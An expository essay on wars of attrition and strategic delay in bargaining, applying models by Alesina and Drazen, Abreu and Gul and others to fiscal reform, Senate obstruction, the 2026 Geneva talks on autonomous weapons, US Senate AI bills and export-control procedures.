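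After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to fall but not on whom to tax. The right wanted taxes on consumption and a flat income tax, while the left wanted a levy on wealth and a more progressive income tax. Britain also had to repair its finances, but the Conservatives were strong enough to do it quickly in a way that suited their own voters. The successful programmes in Italy in 1922–24 and France in 1926 came as the right consolidated its power, and workers bore most of the burden. In Germany, a 1923 law let Gustav Stresemann's government issue fiscal measures by decree, and the government stopped the inflation that November.

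The German opponents, like those in France, may simply have lost the power to block. Israel fits the war of attrition better because parties from both sides shared power in the government that adopted the 1985 programme, and the programme placed a heavier burden on workers than earlier attempts had.

### Testing the model on deficits and inflation

In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested the model's predictions on a large sample of countries between 1960 and 2003. They defined a crisis as a deficit above 4.75% of GDP or inflation above about 14%, roughly the worst 25% of their observations. They then measured how much the deficit or inflation changed over the next one to four years.

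A crisis lowered the deficit by about 1.5% of GDP in the following year in countries without a directly elected president, and by about 3.4% in countries with one. Inflation fell by 3.7 percentage points in the first group and 11.6 in the second. A crisis also lowered the deficit by about 3.6% of GDP where the executive was least constrained, on a seven-point scale, and 1.2% where it was most constrained. Deficits fell more in a crisis when the ruling party had a majority in parliament, but the difference disappeared within a few years.

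The war of attrition model predicts these results if a strong government can impose a settlement on its opponents. Veto player theory predicts them too, because a government that faces fewer vetoes can make larger changes. Alesina and colleagues measured who could block a reform, but not whether anyone was waiting for a rival to give in. Their findings therefore support the importance of vetoes more clearly than they support the war of attrition model.

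New governments also reduced deficits more. Each additional year left in a government's term was associated with a deficit reduction larger by 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP. An election may show one group that it has lost, while both sides have reason to hold out just before an election. But governments may also avoid unpopular cuts when voters are about to judge them. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate these explanations. They found no such pattern for inflation.

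The evidence on crises is also open to other interpretations. An unusually high deficit tends to fall even without a reform, for example when a recession ends. A country with no crisis has little to stabilize, so reforms will follow crises whatever the political mechanism. A crisis can also bring down a government, change people's minds about a policy or frighten lenders. In 1992, after years of growing deficits, Italy had to leave Europe's system of fixed exchange rates and risked defaulting on its debt. The government then cut the deficit. The crisis may have exhausted one side, as in the model, or convinced both sides that the old policy could not continue.

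The best evidence that the size of a crisis matters comes from comparing bad crises with worse ones. Allan Drazen and William Easterly found that countries with the worst inflation often went on to do better than countries that had started with lower inflation. They did not find this pattern for deficits, but Alesina and colleagues found disproportionately large cuts once deficits passed 10.6% of GDP.

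Alesina and Drazen's model implies that reform becomes less likely the longer the instability lasts. In the example with the 75% share, the chance that one of the groups gives in falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% after 20 years, because the groups that would give in easily do so early, leaving the stubborn ones. Alesina and colleagues interpret the model as predicting the opposite, that reform becomes more likely over time. Javier Hamann and Alessandro Prati had looked for such a rise in countries with inflation above 40% a year and not found it, which Alesina and colleagues suggest may be because indexation made the inflation easier to bear. Hamann and Prati's result is not evidence against the model, though a clear fall over time would have been better evidence for it.

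### When foreign aid helps

Because the size of the debt does not affect the timing of the reform, an unexpected gift that pays off part of the debt would not make the reform happen sooner. Economists who extended Alesina and Drazen's model found that a promise of aid has a different effect. Suppose a foreign government promises to pay off half the debt in a year and cover half of public spending from then on. Giving in now becomes cheaper, because future taxes will be lower. But giving in after the aid arrives is cheaper still, so both groups also have a new reason to wait.

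Which effect is stronger depends on how much a group is suffering. Until the aid arrives, a group that gives in pays α*rB* a year in taxes, while one that holds out loses γ*r*(θ + ½)*B* a year to inflation and other harmful taxes. The promise of aid makes a group give in sooner if holding out hurts more than the taxes would, and later if it hurts less.

In the example with the 75% share, the dividing line is a θ of 1. Groups above it are still in the contest early on, and a promise made after one year raises each group's chance of giving in from 4.8% to 5.7% a year. After about seven years without a reform, both groups must be below the line, and the same promise made after ten years lowers the chance from 3.3% to 3.0%. A donor who wants to speed up reform should therefore decide early and pay quickly, which is difficult in practice. George Marshall made the case for American aid to Europe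 in June 1947, and Congress did not begin to debate it until about six months later.

Alesina and colleagues argue that aid to only one group can also end a stalemate by convincing the other that it will lose, while loans without binding conditions can prolong a stalemate by making it easier for everyone to bear. They found that countries in an inflation crisis that took part in an International Monetary Fund programme reduced inflation by 13 to 21 percentage points more over the next two to four years than those that did not, but they found no consistent effect on deficits. Governments that ask for help may already have decided to reform, so the difference in inflation may not be due to the programmes.

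### More than two sides

Adding people to a war of attrition can lengthen it even when any one of them could end it. Suppose each housemate loses £10 a week while the music rule stays at 10 pm, and all of them know this. If Ruth and Omar lived alone, each would be willing to wait only if the other had a 1 in 30 chance of buying the £300 carpet each week. They would wait 15 weeks on average. With Lena in the house, Ruth needs the same 1 in 30 chance from the other two combined, so each of them buys at half the rate. The average wait rises to 20 weeks, and with ten housemates it would be 27.

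The result differs when there are several prizes and people who give up stop paying. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Bulow and Klemperer 1999) considers a market that can support only some of its firms. If there are five firms and room for two, the two weakest leave immediately, even though no firm knows what the market is worth to the others. The weakest firm gains nothing from outlasting one rival while another firm would still have to leave. The remaining three hold out until one of them gives up.

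If firms keep paying after they give up, none of them gives up early to save money. For example, when companies are choosing a common technical standard, all of them lose sales until the choice is final, even those that have abandoned their own proposal. Bulow and Klemperer find that in such cases the time at which each firm gives up does not depend on what the others do or on how many must give up. They use their model to explain how long it takes to assemble enough votes to pass a bill.

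Li's model is closer to the carpet problem, but people in it can differ in how much providing the good would cost them, how patient they are and how much they are likely to value it. At most one person might act immediately. At least two take part in the contest from the start, and the others may join later, one after another. Each of them stays out while the chance that somebody else will act soon is high enough to make waiting worthwhile.

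People's beliefs about each other also affect who pays, so a reputation for wanting a change can be expensive. If everyone thinks Omar probably cares a lot about late music, the others will wait for him to buy the carpet. Since they are less likely to buy it, Omar gains less by waiting and buys it sooner, even if he cares no more than they do.

In very large groups whose members have the same costs and patience, Li finds that the loss from delay depends on the highest value anyone might place on the good. If it costs £300 to provide and nobody could value it at more than £1,000, delay destroys about 30% of its value for everyone. Adding more people does not reduce this loss.

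Li applies the model to the Mekong River, where attackers killed 13 crew members on two Chinese cargo ships in October 2011. The attack took place in the Golden Triangle, which had long been a centre of the drug trade, but none of the surrounding countries had taken the lead in policing it. Within months, China organized joint patrols with Myanmar, Thailand and Laos. In Li's interpretation, the attack raised the value China might place on security above anyone else's, so it stopped waiting. But the attack also gave China a reason to act whatever the others did, so its response can be explained without a war of attrition.

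### Why not split the cost?

The fixed share is probably the least realistic part of Alesina and Drazen's model. The groups fight for years over who pays 75% of the bill and never consider paying half each. In the example, an immediate even split would cost each group 50% of the bill. A group with a θ of 0.75 would accept the split, because it can expect to lose about 68% by fighting, counting both its taxes and the damage from inflation. A group with a θ of 0.25 would refuse, because its rival will almost certainly give in first and it can therefore expect to lose only 48%.

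Only about 4% of possible groups are tough enough to prefer fighting. But if refusing an even split made a group look tough, weaker groups would have a reason to refuse it too, so bargaining may not remove the delay. In *Bargaining over reform*, Hsieh (2000) lets the two parties negotiate the shares and still uses the model to explain delay. In *Delay in Fiscal Reform*, Katayama (2008) has them take turns making offers when neither knows how much the other is suffering. The parties can still show toughness by delaying, but they agree sooner on average than with fixed shares if they are patient or if the fixed shares would have been very unequal.

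Assuming a fixed share thus probably exaggerates how long the groups would fight over something as easy to divide as a tax bill. The assumption is more plausible where the parties can't split the difference. Farrell and Simcoe describe committees that set technical standards by consensus, in which firms have strong interests in particular technologies and may have no effective way to compromise. Each technology's supporters argue or hold out until one side gives in.

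## Running out the clock: delay by those who prefer the default

Both groups in Alesina and Drazen's model suffer from inflation while they wait, so each has some reason to end the contest. A party that prefers the default has much less reason to do so, and if the talks have a deadline, it can win by refusing to agree until the deadline passes.

Suppose a river committee must agree unanimously on any new limit on factory waste. The proposed limit would cost the factory owner on the committee £4 million. Refusing it costs the owner £0.5 million a month in legal fees and bad publicity. The talks end in six months, and if the committee hasn't agreed by then, the old rules stay.

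Refusing until the end would cost the owner £3 million, which is less than the limit would cost, so the owner would rather refuse. But the owner would accept a weaker limit today if it cost less than £3 million.

| Months left | Cost of refusing until the end | What the owner will accept now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £5 million | The full limit, at £4 million |
| 6 | £3 million | A limit costing less than £3 million |
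| 4 | £2 million | A limit costing less than £2 million |
| 2 | £1 million | A limit costing less than £1 million |

The owner concedes less as the deadline approaches, so the other members should try to settle early.

With ten months available for talks, the owner gives in at once, provided the others will stay for all ten. They may not stay if the limit is all or nothing and the meetings cost them money too. Once fewer than eight months remain, the owner would rather sit out the rest than give in. The others know this, so they have no reason to keep paying for meetings after that point. The owner therefore needs to refuse for only a little over two months, at a cost of about £1 million.

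A possible extension also weakens the owner's position. If the committee might extend its six months of talks by another six, the owner risks paying a further £3 million. When the chance of an extension is above one in three, refusing costs the owner more than £4 million on average, so the owner gives in at the start.

An owner who can refuse for free concedes nothing, however long the talks last. But if the limit takes effect automatically at the deadline, refusing is pointless, because the owner still pays the £4 million, plus legal fees. Supporters of the original start date for the EU's high-risk AI duties had the advantage of an automatic default in 2026.

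Delay can also be profitable even when the limit is certain to pass eventually. If the limit would cost the owner £1 million for each month in force, each month of refusal saves £1 million and costs only £0.5 million, so the owner will keep refusing.

If everyone knew these figures, the committee would settle on the first day instead of arguing for six months. It may fail to settle if the others don't know how much refusing costs the owner. Suppose the monthly cost is equally likely to be £0.5 million or £0.1 million, the others can make only one offer, and they gain from a limit whatever the owner loses. An owner with either monthly cost would accept a limit costing just under £0.6 million, but only one with the higher monthly cost would accept a limit costing just under £3 million. The others ask for the more costly limit because an even chance of getting it is worth almost £1.5 million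 to them. Half the time the owner refuses and the river gets no new limit.

### A reputation for never giving in

An owner who loses a lot by refusing has good reason to pretend otherwise. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a similar pretence. Two people divide a sum of money, and each has some chance of being *obstinate*, which means always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. Ordinary people can copy this behaviour, but any sign of flexibility gives them away. In effect they can only stick to their demand or accept the other person's, so the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

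Suppose Ruth and Omar are dividing a £100 rent refund. Each demands £60, and whoever gives in gets £40. Money loses 5% of its value to them each month they wait, so waiting a month costs either of them 5% of £40, or £2. Winning brings £20 more than giving in. As with the two birds, each will wait only if the other has at least a 10% chance of giving in each month.

Now suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of being obstinate and Omar a 1% chance. If each gives in at a rate of 10% a month, then after 23 months only an obstinate Ruth would still be holding out. It would take 46 months to be equally sure that Omar was obstinate. But an ordinary Omar would give in as soon as he was sure Ruth was obstinate, so an ordinary Ruth would not give in shortly before then. Abreu and Gul show that both must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. Here that requires a 90% chance that Omar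 gives in at the start. If he doesn't, the chance that he is obstinate rises to 10%, the same as Ruth's, and the two may hold out for up to 23 months.

Patience has much the same effect. If each has a 1% chance of being obstinate but money loses value twice as fast for Omar, there is again a 90% chance that he gives in immediately. Asking for less helps too. If they were equally patient and each had a 1% chance of being obstinate, but Ruth asked for £55 and Omar for £60, she would have a 40% chance of winning at once, because her lower demand would leave him with more to lose by waiting and less to gain. When obstinate people are very rare and there are many possible demands to copy, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears and the more patient person gets more. If Omar were twice as impatient as Ruth, she would get two thirds of the money.

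Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate bargainers. As the theory predicts, the human subjects copied those bargainers' demands.

Neither Ruth nor Omar has any of the money while they argue. The factory owner already has their preferred rules, so others will readily believe the owner can wait, and may offer a very weak limit on the first day or never propose one. Counting long delays therefore underestimates the advantage of preferring the default, just as counting vetoes underestimates the power of a veto.

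The other side can gain an advantage if it controls when the talks end. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* extends this kind of model to a negotiator who can threaten to leave unless the other accepts a demand, and who might be stubborn enough to do it. The threat removes the inefficient delay and shifts bargaining power towards whoever can influence the deadline.

### Agreements in the last seconds

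In experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker gave pairs of people a few minutes to bargain. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changing the prizes and what the players knew about them affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

Both players in these experiments disliked the default, which left them with nothing. But they lost almost nothing by waiting a few minutes, so they had little reason to concede before the end. A last-minute agreement is therefore poor evidence that a player was content to let the time run out. The outcome at the deadline is better evidence, because a player who likes the default can let the talks fail, while one who dislikes it has to give way or lose everything.

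### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

A lasting agreement gives both sides more reason to hold out for good terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) divides cooperation between countries into two stages. The countries first bargain over which agreement to have, and then they have to keep each other from breaking it.

Earlier theorists concentrated on the second stage. They argued that countries cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. A country that shoots down its rival's spy satellites, for example, can expect to lose its own. Fearon accepts this but points out that a long future also raises the stakes in the first stage.

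Suppose two countries can choose between two versions of an arms treaty. Either version is worth 10 a year to both, but each country would gain another 2 a year from the version it prefers. A country that holds out for a year loses that year's 10. If the treaty will last four years, better terms are worth only 8 in total, which is less than the country loses by holding out. If it will last thirty years, they are worth 60, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in six of persuading the other side.

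Fearon argues that his theory may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the earlier theory does. His theory also suggests a use for short agreements and review clauses, which give countries less to fight over. But a country that expects an agreement to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

In Fearon's account, the countries prefer several possible agreements to no agreement and disagree only about which is best. If one of them prefers the default to every agreement on offer, better terms within that range won't persuade it. But to outsiders, a country holding out for a better treaty looks the same as one that wants no treaty.

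### Obstruction in legislatures

Legislators who cannot defeat a bill can still use up the time available to pass it. Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler studied the US Senate before 1917, when it had no formal rule for ending debate, and treated filibusters as wars of attrition. Senators who obstructed a bill had to keep talking, and the majority had to stay nearby and put off its other business. Narrow majorities often passed their bills anyway. They had more trouble shortly before Congress adjourned, as we would expect from the river committee, where refusing until the end becomes easier as the deadline approaches. Some of this pattern may simply reflect that the most controversial bills were left until the end.

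Since the 1970s the Senate has usually moved on to other business during a filibuster, so senators seldom have to talk through the night. Obstruction now takes much less effort, and a minority that can obstruct with almost none has little reason to compromise. LegBranch argues that a determined majority could still wear the minority down. That could be true, but the majority would first have to make obstruction hard work again.

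In *Limited Obstruction* (2018), Christian Fong and Keith Krehbiel analyse a minority that can delay bills but not kill them. Such a minority can still gain concessions because time for debate is scarce.

Suppose an ordinary bill takes ten hours and is worth 3 to the majority, and the minority can make one important bill take thirty. Passing the important bill then means giving up three ordinary ones, worth 9 in total, instead of one. If the bill is worth less than 9, the majority drops it. If it is worth more, the majority can pass it, but would accept amendments that reduced its value by up to 6 in return for a quick vote.

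### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines. The parties decide by consensus. Many international bodies can at least settle procedural disputes by a vote, but the convention's parties cannot, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

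In 2026 an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had ten days to work on "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). In September the group agreed on a text defining the weapons (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The next step was the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The UN and the Red Cross had said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

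Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding protocol. Jurist reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

The opponents held vetoes, but they also argued their case. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments answered that the laws of war had not been written with automated targeting in mind.

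The first dispute was about observers' right to speak. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to accept the agendas of two smaller meetings, on mines and on explosives left behind after wars, unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that their session would stop if any party complained. Løvold reports that Russia's real target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

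On 16 November Russia also blocked the agenda of the Review Conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that delegates got round this by meeting informally, without observers. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that not everyone has accepted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the next night.

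| Stage | What governments would do | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for 2026 | Consider and formulate elements of an instrument | Undecided |
| Proposal with majority support | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear, since few delegates knew what the term meant |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions | Undecided |
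| Saturday, by 3:30 am | Elaborate an instrument | Undecided |

The UN talks on regulating "killer robots" were due to end at 6 pm on Friday. Russia spent much of the day raising objections and proposing minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. At 2 am Russia was still objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30. Negotiators announced an agreement an hour later. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

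Most of the late concessions came from the side with more supporters. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that its members feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's 2026 sessions were over, so without a new mandate its work would have stopped, at least until another meeting revived it. Supporters of a treaty would have minded this much more than Russia or the United States. Continuing past the deadline didn't help the supporters either, because one night of talks is a very small burden for a government that can accept the default.

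The opponents also made concessions, though smaller ones. The United States had wanted five years of talks on optional guidelines and accepted two years of work on an instrument that could become binding. The new mandate covers the instrument itself and not, like the old one, only elements of it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The mandate was easier to accept because it committed nobody to a treaty, and Russia and the United States will still be able to block a binding protocol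 in 2028.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had all resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Without Russia's veto, the word "negotiate" might have stayed in the text that night, but a mandate for a binding treaty would still have needed American consent.

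### Tactical delay or sincere doubt?

A government may delay because it needs to learn more. Suppose it thinks a new rule is equally likely to benefit it by 0.4 a year or harm it by 0.5 a year, for twenty years. Agreeing now has an expected value of −1, so the government refuses. If two years of research would show whether the rule is beneficial or harmful, the government can wait and agree only if it is beneficial. It then has an even chance of gaining 0.4 a year for the remaining eighteen years, so waiting has an expected value of 3.6.

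Waiting has this value only if the government will learn something in the meantime. If it can learn the rule's effects only by trying the rule, waiting is worth nothing. A two-year trial is then worth 3.5, because the government either keeps a rule that brings it 8 or loses 1 before the rule expires. The expiry must be automatic, as with the spending increase in a recession.

A government with sincere doubts should be able to say what it wants to find out, and should welcome research into it. It should also be willing to set a date for deciding or to accept a trial that expires. A government that only wants delay gains nothing from these offers and will tend to find new objections to them. This test is imperfect, because a patient government can agree to a study and then dispute its findings.

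By this test, the American proposal for five more years of talks doesn't look like a search for information about whether binding rules are needed. It specified optional guidelines in advance, so the talks could not have led to binding rules whatever they revealed. Russia argued that existing law was enough, so it did not present itself as undecided either. A government that believes this can honestly refuse every new rule. Delay is then a more polite way to refuse, and in a body that decides by consensus it blocks new rules just as effectively.

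Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate" is harder to interpret. The text at 2 am no longer promised a binding treaty, and Russia could have vetoed one later anyway. It may have wanted to use up time, or expected negotiations to create pressure that would be hard to resist in 2028. The missing instructions are equally ambiguous. Moscow may really have sent none, but claiming to have no authority to give way is also a way to imitate an obstinate bargainer.

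The dispute over the agenda is weaker evidence of a plan to stall the weapons talks than it first appears. Russia made the same demand at two meetings on other subjects, and its quarrel with the EU is enough to explain why. Whatever the motive, the demand used up time in a five-day conference.

Meanwhile, AI-assisted weapons are spreading, and The Straits Times reported that armed forces have already used them in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. As more armies come to depend on them, more governments will have a reason to oppose restrictions, so supporters of a treaty may face a worse default in 2028. But governments will also know more by then about what the weapons do, which could help them write better rules. Waiting two years is worthwhile only if the benefit of that knowledge outweighs the harm from the weapons' spread.

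### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the convention. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 both came from separate negotiations, after talks under the convention failed to produce a ban. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" of this kind for autonomous weapons. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States agreed to legal restrictions within the convention.

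The disadvantage is that a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty can still influence countries outside it. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991, perhaps partly because of the stigma the ban created, but in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine. The absence of a major power can also lead members to leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, began withdrawing from the mine treaty because they saw Russia as a threat.

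Suppose a treaty that includes the major powers would be worth 10 to its supporters over twenty years, and one without those powers would be worth 3. If the supporters could choose only once, they should stay in the consensus forum only if it had more than a 30% chance of producing the full treaty.

But they can also stay for two years and leave if the talks fail. Waiting would reduce the value of either treaty by a tenth, to 9 or 2.7. Staying is then worthwhile if the chance of a full treaty is above about 5%, because 2.7 + 6.3 × 0.05 is just over 3. Accepting another two-year mandate is therefore reasonable even with little hope of success. The danger is that the same argument will apply again in 2028. Supporters who always believe the chance is slightly above 5% can wait indefinitely, which is close to what Løvold feared when he said the draft looked designed to keep the talks trapped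 "for years to come".

A believable threat to leave can also improve the offer inside the forum. Suppose that if the river committee fails, the towns downstream will adopt their own limit and stop buying from the factory, costing the owner £2 million. Refusing for six months now costs £5 million in all, so the owner accepts the full limit. Even if the delay itself cost nothing, the owner would accept any limit costing less than £2 million. Supporters of a weapons treaty could create similar pressure by starting to prepare a separate negotiation before the 2028 decision. This would change what the major powers accept in Geneva only if they would dislike the resulting treaty and could not comfortably ignore it.

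The UN General Assembly is another possible forum, since it decides by vote and no country has a veto. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution there on autonomous weapons, but it only encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots found extremely disappointing. Many governments that could have outvoted the major powers evidently hesitated to start negotiations without them. They may have had good reason, because the United States and Russia are among the leading developers of these weapons, and a treaty without them would leave many of the most advanced systems unrestricted.

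## Congress and federal agencies deciding on AI

In Geneva, one government's objection was enough to stop a decision. One senator's objection can likewise stop the US Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent, but the bill can still pass by a slower route.

A senator can ask for *unanimous consent* to pass a bill at once. If nobody objects, the bill passes without a recorded vote. This is a consensus rule with as many as 100 possible objectors, so it suits bills that no senator strongly opposes. If each senator independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none of the 100 objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 5% each, it drops to about 0.6%, even though an average of 95 senators would let the bill through.

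### Three objections in two weeks

On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the company, not the government. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that Kennedy did not know whether anyone would object. He chose this route because he thought passing an AI bill any other way "would be impossible" before the November elections and unlikely even in the *lame duck*, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

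Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected to the bill. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He feared that the bill would apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could mean more delay.

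Taken at face value, these positions leave room for a compromise. A bill limited to the few most powerful models would address the concern about prescriptions. A study with a fixed end date and a guaranteed vote afterwards would give Paul the information he wants without delaying a decision indefinitely. If Paul rejected both, it would be fair to conclude that he opposes any such requirement.

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried the same procedure on 29 September with a bill that would give federal reviewers access to AI models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The next day Cruz also blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)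 describes a long-running rift between the two over how to regulate AI.

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating his own AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. A chair in that position has a reason to object to other senators' bills even if he likes parts of them, because he can't use provisions that have already passed as bargaining chips in his own talks. He may also simply have disliked both bills.

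### Floor time and sixty votes

An objection ends the request for unanimous consent, but the bill remains pending. Its supporters can still take it through a *markup*, a committee meeting to debate and amend it, and ask the majority leader for time on the Senate floor.

If opponents don't cooperate, the Senate majority leader needs 60 votes to end debate on whether to take up the bill, and 60 again to end debate on the bill itself. A day must pass between filing each motion to end debate and voting on it, and each successful vote allows up to 30 more hours of debate. A single senator can therefore make a bill with 99 supporters take a week or more. A bill without 60 supporters fails however much time the leader gives it, which is the situation Krehbiel's gridlock interval describes.

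We can therefore infer almost nothing from Paul's objection about how much support Kennedy had, because one senator's objection stops a bill with 99 supporters just as it stops one with 20. The 99 would have to persuade the leader to give their bill a week of Senate time over other business. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut were already trying to do this for their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A leader can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote, and then no senator has to oppose it in public.

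The bipartisan talks were about a more ambitious bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were meeting this duty, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

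This draft resembles the trade between Ana and Ben over defence and social security. Senators who want federal safety rules get them in exchange for removing the state laws, which other senators dislike because they differ from state to state. If the talks fail, the state laws stay, so some regulation remains. A company therefore gains from delay if it objects more to the proposed federal duties than to the state laws, and loses if the reverse is true.

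*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely to lead to action that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

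An approaching election can stall talks even when both parties want a law. Suppose agreeing now is worth 5 to each party, while waiting is worth 7 to the party that gains seats and 2 to the other. Waiting is worth less in total, 9 instead of 10, because months pass without a law. A party should wait only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of gaining seats. If each party puts its own chance at 70%, each expects 5.5 from waiting and they don't reach a deal, although at least one of them must be too optimistic. The senators' disagreements over the content of the bill may be enough to explain the delay in 2026, but such optimism would have made it worse.

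Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November, leaving at most two months, including the holidays, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to start again. Opponents of new AI laws didn't need 41 votes to block a bill during that time if the Senate stayed busy with other things. In early December the companies were still, as VandeHei (2026) put it in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, policing themselves.

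### Who can stop the export of a chip?

Federal agencies can change AI policy without a vote in Congress. American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, for example, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set the timetable for settling disagreements among them, and the bureau's *Part 750* still follows it.

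| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees can appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
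| A department that disagrees can appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board decides by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department that disagrees can appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to the 90 days that the order allows for settling an application or sending it to the President, who has no deadline.

None of the three reviewing departments has a veto. If Defense objects to a sale that Commerce favours, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the commerce secretary appoints, decides the dispute alone. Defense can then delay the licence for another 37 days by appealing at every stage, but it stops the sale only if it wins over a majority or the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the others, which a defence secretary is unlikely to do over a small order.

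Defense can't block an export by staying silent, because a department that doesn't send a recommendation and its reasons within 30 days counts as having no objection. Commerce often can, because the chips stay in the United States if it never decides. The order tells officials to finish within 90 days but gives nobody a right to enforce that deadline in court. The 90 days also don't include time when the applicant is answering questions, or when officials are checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government.

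### Easier to restrict than to release

The government also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, including many goods that other buyers can get without one. The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

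The same committee approves *validated end-users*, trusted buyers that can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each order. The voting rules here are reversed, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* shows.

| Decision by four departments | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a company on the Entity List | 3 | Any two |
| Take a company off the Entity List | 4 | Any one |
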